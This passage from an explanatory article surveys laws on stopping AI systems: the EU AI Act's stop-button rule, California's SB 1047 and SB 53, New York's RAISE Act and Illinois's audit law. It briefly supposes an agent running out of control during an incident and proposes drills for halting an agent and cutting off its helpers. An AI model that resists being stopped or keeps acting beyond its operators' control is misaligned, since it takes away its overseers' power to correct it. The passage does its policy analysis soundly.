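The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a stop button. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or judge whether people can repay a loan. Their makers must design them so that a person can oversee them properly, override their output and interrupt them with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system must then halt "in a safe state". This condition makes the rule much more demanding, because a button that stopped a system halfway through moving customers from one database to another might not satisfy it.

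Companies don't yet have to meet the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. These were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). Even once they apply, an agent that moves billing records would probably not count as high-risk.

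A broader California bill from 2024, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down training and every copy they controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which California passed the following year, has been in force since January 2026 and contains no such requirement.

SB 53 instead gives some legal force to companies' own promises. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, and can be fined up to $1 million for a violation. It may still rewrite the framework, but it must publish the changes and its reasons. The law also requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time the model is released, which would have made it harder for Google to publish the Gemini card three weeks late. But no report is required when a developer shares a model mainly to develop or evaluate it, so companies could still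 argue about what "experimental" means.

Developers must also send the state regular summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in using their models internally. If the employees who spoke to Axios are right, these summaries could be the most valuable part of SB 53. But they are not public, and the law doesn't give the state the power to order a company to stop training.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Faster reporting lets officials warn other companies during an attack, but it does little for the company whose agent is out of control, because that company needs to act within minutes.

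The federal government has only issued a warning. According to NDTV, President Donald Trump's AI task force told companies in October 2026 that they "must immediately disclose incidents" and repair any harm, but did not specify any consequences for failing to do so.

Illinois will be the first state to require outside checks. Its law, SB 315, also begins in 2027 and will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). If auditors check only whether a company followed its own framework, they could pass a company that has never practised withdrawing a model. A more useful audit would include a drill requiring the company to stop a working agent, cut off its helpers and account for everything the agent left unfinished.
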